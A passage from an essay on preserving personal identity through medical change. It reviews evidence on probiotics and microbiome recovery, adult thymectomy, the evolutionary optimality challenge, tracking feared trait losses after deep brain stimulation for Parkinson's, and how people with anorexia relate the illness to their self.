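| No treatment | 7 | Faster than with the probiotic | Decreased, mainly in the gut's contents |

So the standard remedy delayed the return of the microbes it was supposed to help. In laboratory dishes, substances that *Lactobacillus* bacteria release helped suppress gut microbes, which suggests one way the probiotic could cause the delay. The mice also recovered more slowly on the probiotic, although its bacteria settled in them much less readily than in people.

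The extra resistance genes came from other bacteria that already carried them and had multiplied, not from the probiotic strains. Montassier and colleagues could not see this in stool, so a doctor who tested only stool would have missed it. Among ten people who took the same product without having had antibiotics, the number of resistance genes fell in the six whose gut lining let the probiotic bacteria settle. Whether this probiotic is good for someone seems to depend on the person and on what has just happened to her, so a helper can't judge it for people in general.

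Khoruts (2018) notes in *Targeting the microbiome* that bile acid processing was among the functions that recovered late, so protection against *C. difficile* might have been weaker for longer. But he adds that the experiment did not measure clinical effects, and nothing in it shows that the eight people on the probiotic became ill more often.

Reid, Gadir and Dhir (2019), in *Probiotics*, object that the experiment tested one product on a few healthy people, who took high doses of antibiotics and had their bowels emptied twice in 28 days. They say it can't support conclusions about probiotics in general, and they cite two trials with contrary results. In one, a probiotic restored normal gut microbes both in infants who had taken antibiotics and in infants born by cesarean. In the other, patients took a different product at a much higher dose and for twice as long, and ended up with more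 diverse microbes. All three authors have ties to Seed, a company that develops microbial therapies, but their objection to generalizing from one product is fair. The second trial is weaker evidence against Suez and colleagues than it looks, because a gut can become more diverse without recovering its original microbes.

Research on rats supports the value of stored microbes more than the harm from probiotics. *Antibiotic course frequency and recovery strategies alter gut microbial composition and metabolism* (Abaakil, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some rats received the same commercial probiotic after repeated antibiotics. A week later, rats that got their own microbes back had more diverse gut bacteria than those given the probiotic or left alone, but this advantage was gone by the second week. The probiotic did not clearly slow recovery. After three weeks,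 all the treated groups still differed from rats that had never had antibiotics.

Sun, Dulencin and colleagues (2026), in *Autologous fecal microbiota transplantation restores the infant gut microbiome and metabolome*, describe two infants who took amoxicillin for ear infections. One received its own stored microbes and was close to its earlier mix within 14 days. The other was still some way from its own earlier mix throughout the six-month follow-up. Diversity recovered in both after about two weeks, so a clinic that tracked only diversity would have called both recoveries complete. Two infants can't establish much, and these two differed in their resistance genes before treatment. An infant's microbes also change a lot as the child grows, so the old mix may not be the right goal.

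If stored microbes do work, they partly solve the helper's problem even when nobody knows what each species does, because she can save a sample first and later restore microbes she never identified.

### The adult thymus

The thymus produces T cells, a type of immune cell, mainly before birth and in childhood. After puberty it shrinks and turns largely to fat. Surgeons sometimes remove it during heart operations to reach the heart and its vessels more easily.

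According to Harvard's account, Kameron Kooshesh learned in a neurology lecture as a medical student that surgeons remove the thymus to treat myasthenia gravis, because this stops T cells from helping to destroy nerve endings. On the surgical wards, he learned that the adult thymus is vestigial. These two lessons are hard to reconcile, because if removing an organ changes the course of a disease, the organ was presumably doing something.

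In a 2023 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kooshesh and colleagues compared 1,146 adults who had lost their thymus in surgery with 1,146 demographically similar people who had similar operations and kept theirs. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Study Reveals Unexpected Importance of the Thymus in Adults* (2023) reports that within five years, 8.1% of those without a thymus had died, against 2.8% of those who kept it, and 7.4% had developed cancer, against 3.7%. Autoimmune disease was about equally common in the two groups overall, but it was more common without a thymus (12.3% against 7.9%) once the researchers excluded people who had an infection, cancer or autoimmune disease before surgery. Among 41 people tested an average of about 14 years after surgery, those without a thymus were making fewer new T cells.

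The senior author, David Scadden, concluded that "the thymus is absolutely required for health." This is too strong, because nobody assigned the operations at random. Some patients had their thymus removed because of a tumor or myasthenia gravis, and those illnesses or their treatments could have raised their risk of dying. Matching people by age and sex doesn't remove that difference. The finding about T cells makes a causal effect more plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the deaths the missing thymus caused.

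Other studies have conflicting results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) review several in *Controversies and consensus on immune function and long-term health risks*. A Finnish study found no clear difference in survival between patients who had their thymus removed and patients who had hernia repairs. In France, among 3,611 patients with thymic tumors, those who had surgery had about 15% fewer other cancers than those who didn't. Vessey and Doll (1972), in *Thymectomy and Cancer*, followed 382 people who had their thymus removed to treat myasthenia gravis. Five died of cancers elsewhere in the body, compared with 5.5 expected from the national rate.

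The French and London patients were ill in ways that involved the thymus, so their results are weak evidence about removing a healthy one. A study of mostly incidental removals, which is more relevant to the heart surgeon's question, found nearly the same cancer rate as in the general population (0.87 against 0.81 cases per 100 people per year) but more autoimmune disease (1.3 against 0.7). In a study of chest scans from more than 27,000 adults, people with a healthier-looking thymus tended to live longer. That study avoids the problem of choosing surgical controls, but poor health might itself damage the thymus.

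A heart surgeon doesn't have to settle the dispute to decide whether to remove a healthy thymus. Suppose she sees only a one-in-ten chance that the missing thymus caused the whole gap of 5.3 percentage points in deaths. She should still expect removal to cause about half a death per 100 patients over five years, which is a lot of harm to accept for a better view of the heart. Zhao and colleagues recommend that surgeons stop removing healthy thymuses for access but still remove diseased ones when the patient needs it.

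### Asking why the part is there

Most parts of the body don't have a cohort study. For such cases, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg offer a rule of thumb. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved to be that way? They wrote it with enhancements in mind, but it also applies to removals. If people would be better off without a part, why do they still have it? A helper can look for an answer with three questions:

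1. **Have conditions changed?** A strong appetite for sugar and fat helped people survive when food was scarce. It does more harm where food is always available.
2. **Do people want something that natural selection doesn't favor?** Contraceptives reduce reproduction, which is exactly why people use them. The helper has to name the effect that would have lowered survival or reproduction, and judge it acceptable. If she can't think of one, there may be a bad effect that she has missed.
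3. **Was the change out of reach?** No animal can grow a titanium skeleton. The helper also has to check that natural selection couldn't have produced the same benefit in another way.

If she can't answer yes to any of these, she should leave the part alone until she knows more. A yes removes one reason for suspicion, but the change still needs ordinary safety testing.

The rule advises against drugs that let people sleep much less. Sleep saves energy, and most people in rich countries can easily eat more to make up for sleeping less, so the drugs seem to pass the first question. But Bostrom and Sandberg point out that sleep has other functions, which scientists understand poorly. If those functions are why people sleep as long as they do, eating more doesn't help, and cutting sleep could do serious hidden harm.

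Removing the appendix gets tentative approval on the third question. The appendix easily becomes infected, and before modern surgery an infection could kill a young person. We might expect natural selection to have shrunk it away, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so each step toward having none would have made things worse. Evolution couldn't skip those steps, but a surgeon can remove the whole appendix at once. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) keeps the example but adds "if this story is correct", a sensible caveat because the appendix has some immune function. The paper also supports removal only if it is safe and convenient, and abdominal surgery on a healthy person isn't convenient.

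The challenge is seriously limited as a way to protect what makes a person who she is. Bostrom and Sandberg say that a treatment to reduce jealousy, heartache, anxiety or sadness could pass on the second question, because these feelings helped people survive and reproduce but make them miserable. They may be right about the biology, but a widow may regard her grief as part of her marriage, and a treatment that passed this check could still remove part of who she is. The challenge also doesn't cover what people acquire during their lives, such as a place in a particular choir or a habit of writing at night. Natural selection didn't produce these, so a helper would have to look for their function in that person's history.

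### Are gut microbes part of the self?

Rees and colleagues argue that microbes help make up the self and are not just something people need. They organize the argument around three things biologists have used to define an individual.

The immune system separates the body from what is foreign to it, but gut microbes affect how many immune cells of each type a person has and how strongly those cells react. The boundary between self and nonself therefore depends partly on organisms from outside. As for the brain, changes in rodents' gut microbes accompany changes in social behavior and in responses that resemble anxiety and depression. A person's microbes also carry vastly more genes than her own cells do, and those genes affect traits such as how well a drug works for her. Since the mix of microbes can change independently of her own DNA, her genome alone can't define her. Rees and colleagues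 argue that microbes and human cells together constitute a human being, and that microbes are therefore more than another environmental influence on the body.

Parke, Calcott and O'Malley (2018), in *A cautionary note for claims about the microbiome's impact on the "self"*, reply that the argument conflates six meanings of "self". Besides the three biological ones, "self" can mean what makes humans unlike other animals, a person's own experience of being someone, or the source of free action. Showing that microbes matter to one of these doesn't show that they matter to the others. They imagine a criminal whom the police identify from genetic material at the scene. A court might then excuse her because, in her state of mind, she was not "herself". The court wouldn't be contradicting the police, because they mean different things by "self".

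They also dispute some of the biology. Nobody knows what most gut microbes do, and many are inactive or just passing through. The inactive and passing microbes, they say, help make up a human being about as much as fleas do. Angela Douglas, one of the three authors they are answering, had herself argued elsewhere that people and their microbes don't form a single unit in evolution.

Parke and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least about what makes a person who she is. Rees and colleagues do show that a body is less self-contained than it seems, and a doctor who took that seriously would prescribe antibiotics more carefully. But Khoruts describes how doctors treat patients with recurring *C. difficile* infections by giving them a stranger's gut microbes. The patient's gut community comes to resemble the donor's, and its normal functions return. If the microbes were part of what makes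 the patient who she is, this treatment would replace part of her with part of someone else. It seems much more natural to say that she got better. Rees and colleagues note that a person's microbes are as distinctive as her fingerprints, but someone who burned off her fingerprints would still be herself.

The patient needs something to do what her old microbes did, and another person's microbes can do it. If the body depends on a part, that is a reason to find out what the part does and to replace its function if it has to be removed. But, as with the failed pancreas, this dependence doesn't make the part constitutive of who the person is. Nor is something safe to remove just because it has no biological function, since a woman's body would work well without her faith or her native language.

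Microbes could still matter to identity indirectly. If the rodent findings hold in people, a course of antibiotics might make a patient more anxious or less sociable, and she might no longer feel like herself. Her doctor would have changed traits she cares about by removing microbes she had never heard of. To notice the change, the doctor would need to know what she was like before the treatment.

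## Recording which traits a person would not give up, and checking them after the change

A record of what a patient was like before treatment can't include everything, so her doctor has to choose what to write down. It would help to know which traits people usually regard as central to who they are. Psychologists have tried to find out by asking people about themselves, and by asking relatives about someone an illness had changed.

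### What people say about themselves

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, ran four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would improve their social, emotional or cognitive traits. They also had people rate how fundamental 19 traits were to personal identity. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the ranking. The traits at the top were mostly emotional and social, with kindness first and empathy second. Self-control and creativity fell in the middle. Reflexes came last, and most of the other traits near the bottom were mental skills, such as rote memory, math and episodic memory (memory for events in one's own life).

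People were much more reluctant to enhance a trait such as social comfort than one such as concentration, and their most common concern was authenticity. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, cites what seems to be the same survey as finding that people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. But he also imagines a judge, James, who has a good reason to change a moral trait. James knows that his racist upbringing still makes him harsher toward African-American defendants, and a drug could reduce the bias. So the reluctance is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that changing a moral trait is always a mistake.

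The answers depended on what the researchers asked. How morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Mind Hacks adds that people thought about competition and fairness when they judged what governments should ban. So a doctor who asks a patient whether a treatment would be all right may learn about her ethics but very little about what she considers part of herself.

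Riis and colleagues also tested advertising lines that presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it. These lines raised interest in enhancing a fundamental trait, and people no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental ones. If a slogan can do that, an optimizer that tests different phrasings on its users will probably find one that gets them to agree. It is safer to ask a patient what she wouldn't give up before anyone describes the treatment to her.

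These studies are evidence about what healthy young people say they would add to themselves, and weaker evidence about what they would mind losing. A painter might turn down a pill for creativity because she already has plenty, and still be devastated to lose it. The ranking is also an average, so music's place at eighth from the bottom doesn't show how much music matters to the woman in the choir.

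Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, tested whether the same reluctance applies to brain stimulation. They took eight core and eight peripheral traits from the earlier ranking and asked 894 people about Ceremode, an imaginary device that improves one trait at a time without side effects. About half decided whether to use it on themselves, and the rest decided about other people. Overall, people were as willing to change core traits as peripheral ones, but those deciding for themselves were slightly less willing to change core traits, by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and those deciding for others were more willing by about the same amount.

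The split is small, and half the questions were about repairing the effects of a brain injury, where giving someone back her kindness seems plainly generous. The split is still a little worrying, because a doctor is always deciding about someone else. People also rated changing themselves as more morally acceptable than changing others, so moral acceptability doesn't explain why they were readier to alter other people. Medaglia and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to picture someone else losing their true self than losing their own.

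### What relatives say about someone who has changed

In 2014 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine changes to a person, and argued from the answers that moral capacities matter most to whether someone still seems like the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then tested the idea on real illnesses. They recruited 248 people through online support groups who were close to someone, usually a spouse, with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, tactless and less empathetic. Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory and thinking, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly damages movement.

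Each participant rated how much the patient had changed on a long list of traits. Of these, Strohminger and Nichols used the 15 that an earlier group had judged most relevant to morality and the 15 judged least relevant, which they called personality traits. Participants also answered four questions about identity. The table shows average answers to three of them and a rating of how much the illness interfered with daily life.

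| Disease | Patients | Do you still know who the patient is? (1–5) | Is the patient the same person underneath? (1–5) | Does the patient seem like a stranger? (1–4) | Effect on daily life (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 58 | 4.59 | 4.22 | 1.41 | 4.05 |
| Alzheimer's | 114 | 3.77 | 3.37 | 2.02 | 3.81 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | 3.41 | 2.99 | 2.30 | 3.92 |

The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so severity doesn't explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed to have changed the most. In a statistical model covering all three, moral change was by far the best predictor of perceived identity change. Participants who reported one standard deviation more moral change reported 0.73 standard deviations more identity change, with the other symptoms held constant. Language problems had a small effect (0.15). Memory loss, depression, movement problems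 and changes in the personality traits had no measurable effect.

Memory mattered relatively little to identity in both kinds of study, which is awkward for philosophers who follow John Locke in basing identity on it. But Strohminger and Nichols measured how patients seemed to other people. They had good reasons for this, since dementia patients are often unaware of their illness, and nobody can compare herself with a past self she can't remember. Still, the results don't show how the patients themselves felt. A man who has forgotten his wedding may have lost something he would have called essential, while his wife still recognizes his kindness and feels that he is the same person.

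Another weakness is that the same people supplied both sets of ratings at the same time, years after the symptoms began. A woman whose husband already seems like a stranger may remember him as kinder than he was. The study is also better evidence about changes for the worse than for the better, because these diseases mostly do damage.

Based on this research, a doctor should pay attention to moral traits, which people care about in themselves and notice in others. But she can't rely on a general list, and nobody in these studies had asked patients, before anything happened to them, what they themselves would hate to lose.

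### Asking before surgery

Some doctors who use deep brain stimulation (DBS) have started to ask which traits a patient would not give up. They mostly use DBS for Parkinson's disease, a progressive illness that causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement, when drugs no longer control it. Surgeons usually place the electrodes in a small brain structure called the subthalamic nucleus and connect them to an implanted device much like a heart pacemaker. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, explain that clinicians can adjust the strength, length and frequency of the pulses almost without limit. The patient can switch the system off, and a surgeon can remove it.

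The treatment could plausibly change more than movement. The brain's circuits for movement run next to circuits involved in emotion, motivation and self-control, and current meant for the movement circuits can spread to those nearby. Living with a device in one's head, or suddenly being able to work again, might also change a person.

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a way of checking. They invited every Parkinson's patient whom the Cleveland Clinic approved for DBS over almost two years, provided the patient met some basic conditions, such as having a care partner (usually a husband or wife) who could take part. The procedure is simple enough for other clinics to copy:

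1. Before surgery, the patient names the three personal characteristics she most fears losing, in her own words.
2. She and her care partner separately mark on a line how strongly she shows each one. They also mark how far she is unchanged overall since her first symptom.
3. Both do this again 6 and 12 months after surgery.
4. The researchers compare the marks, for the group and for each patient.

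Of the 52 pairs, 49 completed all three sessions. On average, both patients and care partners gave higher ratings after surgery, meaning that patients showed more of the characteristics they had feared losing. For individuals, Merner and colleagues counted a change of at least one standard deviation between the first session and the six-month session as meaningful. By the patients' own ratings, 23 people had meaningful rises, 4 had meaningful drops, and 22 had neither. Of the 147 characteristics (three per patient), 38 rose and 5 fell.

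The care partners' totals were almost the same, with 37 rises and 5 drops, and the drops again affected 4 patients. But partners reported one drop in kindness-like traits and one in positive emotions, and no patient reported a meaningful drop in either category. Patients reported a physical loss and the loss of a virtue, neither of which any partner reported. So the two sets of ratings can agree well for the group and still disagree about the few people who most need attention.

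### What a standard questionnaire would have missed

The patients most often named traits involving positive emotion, such as humor, optimism, friendliness and energy. Thinking abilities and assorted virtues came next. Kindness, compassion and generosity were in one of the less common categories, although kindness and empathy had topped the ranking by Riis and colleagues. They had asked different questions of different people. The patients averaged 62 years old and had lived with Parkinson's for about nine years. Perhaps someone who has watched an illness wear down her cheerfulness worries more about cheerfulness than about kindness, which she may feel is safe.

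Most earlier studies that used standard scales looked for signs of illness, such as apathy or disinhibition. Others used general personality tests, which score everyone on the same few traits. Wilt and colleagues point out that such scales cover only what their designers chose in advance and don't let a patient explain why something matters to her. Merner and colleagues needed categories for faith in God, intellectual curiosity, athletic ability and loyalty to family to sort what people said. A patient could lose her faith or her sense of humor and still get a normal score for apathy.

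Many earlier studies asked patients to recall, months or years after surgery, what they had been like before it. This procedure also has the advantage that the patient commits to a list in advance, so neither she nor her doctor can decide later that a trait she lost had never mattered.

Still, the results are better evidence that serious losses are uncommon than that DBS makes people more themselves. There was no comparison group of similar patients who didn't have surgery. Merner and colleagues think that people's wish to justify their choice contributed little to the higher ratings, because the follow-ups came so long after the operation. This isn't very convincing, since someone who has had brain surgery may want it to have been worthwhile for much longer than a year. The higher ratings also had no clear connection to how much patients' movement improved. That makes it less likely that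 patients were just pleased about their tremor, but with 49 people the study could easily have missed a modest connection.

The starting point also needs care, because the patients were already ill when they first rated themselves. Their later ratings moved back toward how they remembered being before the disease. For someone like this, the state before surgery isn't the one to preserve. The question about overall change since the first symptom gives the clinic an older baseline, though one that depends on memory.

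A more basic limitation is that the patient names only traits she fears losing, so her three ratings can miss traits she gains. If she becomes reckless, the ratings won't show it unless she happened to name caution, which people seldom think of as precious while they have it. A clinic could also ask what she would be horrified to become.

### Changes a patient may not notice

Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, looked for recklessness directly. They gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients in Oslo before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. Close relatives of 17 patients also filled in one of the questionnaires both times, rating the patients on four aspects of impulsive behavior. The relatives reported that patients had become less likely to think before acting, but the patients' own answers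 on that questionnaire showed no significant change. On another questionnaire, the patients rated themselves as less persistent and less spiritual or self-forgetful than before.

Pham and colleagues conclude that DBS can make people more impulsive and that relatives seem more sensitive to this than patients are. Their evidence for the second point is thin, because they found no significant difference between patients' and relatives' ratings on any of the four scales. One group's change can pass the usual threshold for significance while the other's just misses it, even if both groups reported nearly the same change.

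The first point is uncertain as well. The researchers made 17 before-and-after comparisons, counting each scale once for every group that filled it in. With a threshold of 0.05, they could expect about 17 × 0.05 = 0.85 false alarms if nobody had changed. They found three significant results, with *p*-values of 0.006, 0.024 and 0.027. A strict correction for 17 comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.003, and none of the three would pass. There was no comparison group here either.

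The change in patients' medication supports their conclusion. Some Parkinson's drugs, especially dopamine agonists, can cause gambling, hypersexuality and binge eating. After surgery, the share of patients taking dopamine agonists fell from 92.5% to 45%, so if the drugs had been causing the impulsiveness, it should have decreased. Earlier laboratory studies had also found that people with stimulators have trouble slowing down when a decision is difficult.

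The Oslo study gives clinics a good reason to ask relatives whether a patient has become more impulsive, though it doesn't establish that DBS causes this. Asking takes little effort, and a patient who has stopped thinking before she acts may have trouble noticing the change herself.

### Welcome and unwelcome self-estrangement

A questionnaire can record that someone has changed without showing whether she still feels like herself. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed 17 people treated with deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's. Gilbert distinguishes two kinds of self-estrangement, the experience of no longer recognizing oneself. In restorative self-estrangement, the new state feels unfamiliar but welcome, for example because a patient has recovered abilities she had learned to live without. In deteriorative self-estrangement, she feels that she has lost part of herself.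 The interviews can show what these experiences are like, but there are too few of them to show how common the experiences are.

Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, quote two of Gilbert's patients who described unwelcome changes. One noticed a change on a day when the clinic turned up the current. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me," the patient said, but also knew the cause and expected that someone could fix it. The other had spells of uncontrollable emotion and said, "I felt like I had lost my true self." By contrast, Merner and colleagues cite interviews with nine patients and their partners, some of whom thought DBS had restored the patient's personality. The unwanted changes in that study were mostly temporary or seemed minor next to the benefits.

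The distinction is useful to a doctor because "I don't feel like myself" could mean either kind. A doctor who reacts to the words alone may reduce stimulation that is letting the patient live her life again. She has to ask whether the patient wants to go back to how she was before. Even then the answer may be mixed because, as de Haan and colleagues noted, an unwanted change can feel authentic.

### How often does DBS change people?

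The debate over DBS and identity grew out of three interview studies from the early 2000s. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, recalls that some patients in these studies said they no longer recognized themselves or felt like themselves. Many philosophers then wrote about what DBS might do to the self. But Yves Agid and colleagues, who wrote one of the three studies, thought their patients' troubles came mainly from having to fit back into their families and jobs rather than from a direct change in personality. For example, a couple who have organized their marriage around an illness may struggle when it recedes.

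Gilbert and colleagues later compared this literature with the evidence. Kubu and colleagues report that only 21 of 64 papers with data identified personality changes after DBS, and that Gilbert's group judged 8 of those to offer significant evidence. Kubu and colleagues also argue that personality consists of lasting patterns of feeling, acting and thinking, whereas most changes after DBS are side effects that disappear when clinicians adjust the settings. They think lasting changes more often come from Parkinson's itself, which damages many parts of the brain.

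They are probably right that the early reports made the problem seem more common than it is, but the number of papers supports this less than it seems to. Wilt and colleagues also found little evidence that basic traits such as extraversion change after DBS, but they caution that most studies were small enough to miss all but the strongest effects and that there had been only one randomized trial. Cynthia Kubu also co-wrote all three of the most reassuring Cleveland papers, including the one by Merner and colleagues. Their findings may still be right, but the papers aren't three independent confirmations.

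The definition also largely determines the result. If a change counts as personality change only when it can't be adjusted away, an adjustable treatment will rarely cause it. A man who spends his savings over six months before anyone changes his settings has still been harmed, whatever psychologists call the change. Reversible changes are the most important ones for a doctor to find, because she can do something about them.

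Wilt and colleagues add that researchers have mostly studied only the first layer of personality, a person's basic traits. Beneath those are her goals and values, and then the story she tells about her life. Kubu and colleagues describe an earlier Cleveland study in which patients ranked what they wanted to be able to do, such as keep working or go to a grandson's football games. Most had changed their rankings somewhat within three months of surgery, but these changes weren't significantly related to how much the treatment had helped them do those things. Kubu and colleagues infer that DBS didn't change what people value most. That inference is a bit quick, because stimulation could shift someone's priorities directly, whether or not it helped her achieve them.

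Merner and colleagues worry that exaggerated, frightening stories about deep brain stimulation (DBS) stigmatize people with implants and put others off an effective treatment. Someone who turns down DBS to protect her identity, when it was in little danger, keeps her tremor unnecessarily. Pugh replies that even rare changes can matter a great deal, and that whether someone has changed matters morally even when nobody can tell whether the stimulator caused the change. Both points seem correct. The available evidence suggests that a typical Parkinson's patient should not expect DBS to change who she is, but that her clinic should still check whether it has.

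This conclusion may not extend to psychiatric uses of DBS. In Parkinson's disease, a change in mood or motivation is usually a side effect, but doctors who try DBS for depression aim to change how the patient feels. Researchers have also proposed it for anorexia, which a patient may regard as part of herself.

### Which signs should prompt an adjustment

Turning down the current helps only if the current caused the change. Kubu et al. and Wilt et al. describe several patterns that suggest one cause or another.

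| What people notice | Likely cause | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|---|
| The change begins just after a new setting | Stimulation | Go back to the earlier setting |
| It stops when the stimulator is off and returns when it is on | Stimulation | Change the settings or reposition the electrode |
| New gambling, overspending or hypersexuality in someone taking dopamine drugs | Often the drugs | Lower the dose |
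| Apathy after the doctor reduces those drugs | Often the lower dose | Review the dose |
| Slow change over months or years | Often the disease | Treat the symptoms, as new settings may not help |

These clues can conflict because surgery usually leads to changes in both stimulation and medication. In Pham and colleagues' study, the average dose of dopamine drugs fell by about half during the same three months in which stimulation began. A patient who became listless might need a different setting or just more medication. Switching the stimulator off and on again can separate the two causes, although her tremor will probably come back while it is off. If bleeding during the operation caused the change, adjusting the stimulator won't undo it.

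Knowing the cause tells the clinic whether it can reverse a change. Deciding whether to reverse it is easiest when the patient herself wants that, as the one who said it "wasn't me" apparently did. The decision is also fairly easy when a characteristic she named before surgery has clearly dropped in both her ratings and her partner's. The clinic should then at least offer an adjustment and explain how much it might worsen her movement. The cutoff of one standard deviation shouldn't decide this, because it is a statistical convenience. Merner and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match what matters to patients. A patient might mind a small drop in her sense of humor more than a large drop in her stamina.

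When only the partner sees a loss, the clinic has less evidence. The partner may have noticed something the patient can't, or may just miss having someone to look after. A good next step is to ask both for examples, such as what she bought last month or how she spoke to her sister, since events are easier to check than ratings. If the examples suggest new impulsiveness, the clinic should act quickly. Pham and colleagues note that other researchers have linked poor impulse control to suicide attempts after this kind of surgery.

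### When the patient is pleased and her family is not

The hardest case is a patient who approves of how she has changed. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025), a review of 77 publications, discusses a woman who had deep brain stimulation for severe Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds. Her symptoms decreased greatly, and she preferred her new, more "normal" self, but her family was worried because her political and religious views had changed.

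According to Shaw and colleagues, several researchers have found that patients and relatives see such changes differently. A patient may feel liberated while her family grieves for traits they loved. Some ethicists respond that doctors shouldn't treat identity as belonging to the individual alone, and should include the family in a continuing conversation. This is sensible, but the conversation can end without anyone changing their mind, and someone must still decide what to do about the stimulator.

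The family is worth taking seriously because they knew her before the change. If the current has impaired her judgment, her approval may be a product of the impairment, as Sledge's contentment was a product of the humanoids' operation on him. The family also has evidence she lacks, because they see her behavior from outside.

But there are also reasons to doubt them. People tend to think that another person's true self shares their own values, so a devout family will easily conclude that their daughter was her true self when she was devout. Families may also be mistaken about what caused the change. A woman whose symptoms have kept her at home for years may start to go out, meet people who vote differently and change her mind, as many people without electrodes do.

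The kind of change the family has seen matters. If she sleeps three hours a night, gives away her savings and can't follow an objection, she may be manic, and the clinic has grounds to doubt her approval whatever she now believes about God. Her new views alone are no sign of illness if she can describe her old ones fairly and say why she no longer holds them. Pugh cites an argument by Robyn Bluhm and colleagues that cases involving mania raise a different concern from the ordinary difficulty of adjusting to treatment. The distinction helps because a family can be equally distressed in either case.

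A list from before the surgery would also help. Suppose she had named her sense of humor, her patience and her loyalty to her friends, and all three are as strong as ever. Her family has lost something they valued, but there is no evidence that she has lost anything she wanted to protect. Suppose instead that the first thing on her list was her faith. The clinic should show her what she wrote, tell her that the stimulation may have played a part, and offer to try a lower setting for a while. If she accepts, her old beliefs might or might not return. She might also refuse, because the trial could bring her symptoms back, or because she thinks she was frightened and ill when she wrote the list.

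If she understands all this and still prefers her present life, her family's sadness is not a good enough reason to reverse the treatment against her will. What she agreed to before the operation might complicate this, particularly if she had asked the clinic to preserve her faith even if she later objected. But she is in a much better position than Sledge was, because she remembers what she used to believe, can hear her family's side, and can ask the clinic to turn the current down.

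## Judging traits that are both a symptom and part of someone's identity

The woman whose religious views changed during stimulation could remember what she had believed before it. Someone who has been ill since her early teens may have no adult life without the illness to compare with. If she calls the illness part of who she is, her doctor can't simply accept that, because the illness may have shaped her judgment. But she knows more about her own life than the doctor does, so it would be foolish to ignore her.

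Philosophers and psychiatrists have discussed this problem at length in relation to anorexia nervosa. People with anorexia restrict their eating until they are dangerously thin and are intensely afraid of gaining weight. Many don't want to recover. Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues (2021) report in *Externalizing your eating disorder* that 46% of patients recover fully. About 20% stay ill long term, and 5% die of the disorder.

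### What people with anorexia say about it

In 2011 Tony Hope, Jacinta Tan, Anne Stewart and Raymond Fitzpatrick published an interview study of people with anorexia. They had not asked about authenticity or identity, but according to Therapy Toronto's summary, almost everyone they interviewed talked about an "authentic self", and for almost all of them its relationship to the anorexia was a significant issue. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that many saw the anorexia as separate from their real self, and that some described a power struggle between the two.

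People with anorexia differ in whether they see the disorder as part of themselves. Voswinkel and colleagues interviewed 14 women, aged 17 to 34, at a Dutch clinic. One felt that anorexia was "something from the outside". Another said that she and the disorder had "fused together", and a third was afraid that she would lose a great part of herself without it. Their views had no apparent connection to their weight or to how long ago they had been diagnosed, though 14 people are too few to rule out a connection.

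Some of the women had also changed their minds. One at first thought "I am my eating disorder", but as she got better this gradually became "I have an eating disorder." The obvious explanation is that recovery helped her think more clearly. Starvation may well affect how people think about what matters to them. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, four of eight patients had trouble identifying their own values, and the disorder was especially powerful in those four at the time. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, add that anxiety can dominate a patient's beliefs about eating, so that the reasons she gives for a decision aren't her actual reasons for it.

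But she might also have picked up the new description from her clinic. Many clinicians teach patients to externalize anorexia, or treat it as separate from themselves. One of the Dutch patients described staff placing the eating disorder in a chair and pointing to it as the one now speaking. Hope and his coauthors think that seeing the anorexia as inauthentic may help many people overcome it. That is a good reason to encourage the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea is true.

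Treatment can also have the opposite effect, leading a patient to build an identity around an illness. In *Being and doing anorexia nervosa*, O'Connell (2021) describes how she came to value an identity based on her diagnosis while she was an inpatient. She learned to prize medical markers of illness, and she thinks this prolonged her self-starvation. If she is right, a doctor whose patient says "this is who I am" should ask when the patient started to think so, because the belief may have formed after admission.

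Externalizing can lead to a mistake like the one an optimizer makes about noise. Once the family and the clinic believe that the illness produces the patient's bad decisions, they can attribute anything they dislike to the illness. One Dutch patient said that her parents did this with everything they disliked, although some of it was what she "genuinely wanted or did not want". Voswinkel and colleagues call this epistemic injustice, which here means wrongly refusing to treat the patient as a credible source of knowledge about herself. It probably also harms treatment, since a patient who expects nobody to believe her has little reason to say what she wants.

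Patients themselves accept that others should sometimes overrule them. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women with current or recent anorexia. All of them thought doctors should treat someone against her will if necessary to save her life. Many had resisted treatment and were grateful afterward. One hated to think that "just because I said 'no' I would have been left." Several argued that a patient's acceptance of death usually results from the disorder and is not her true or fixed view.

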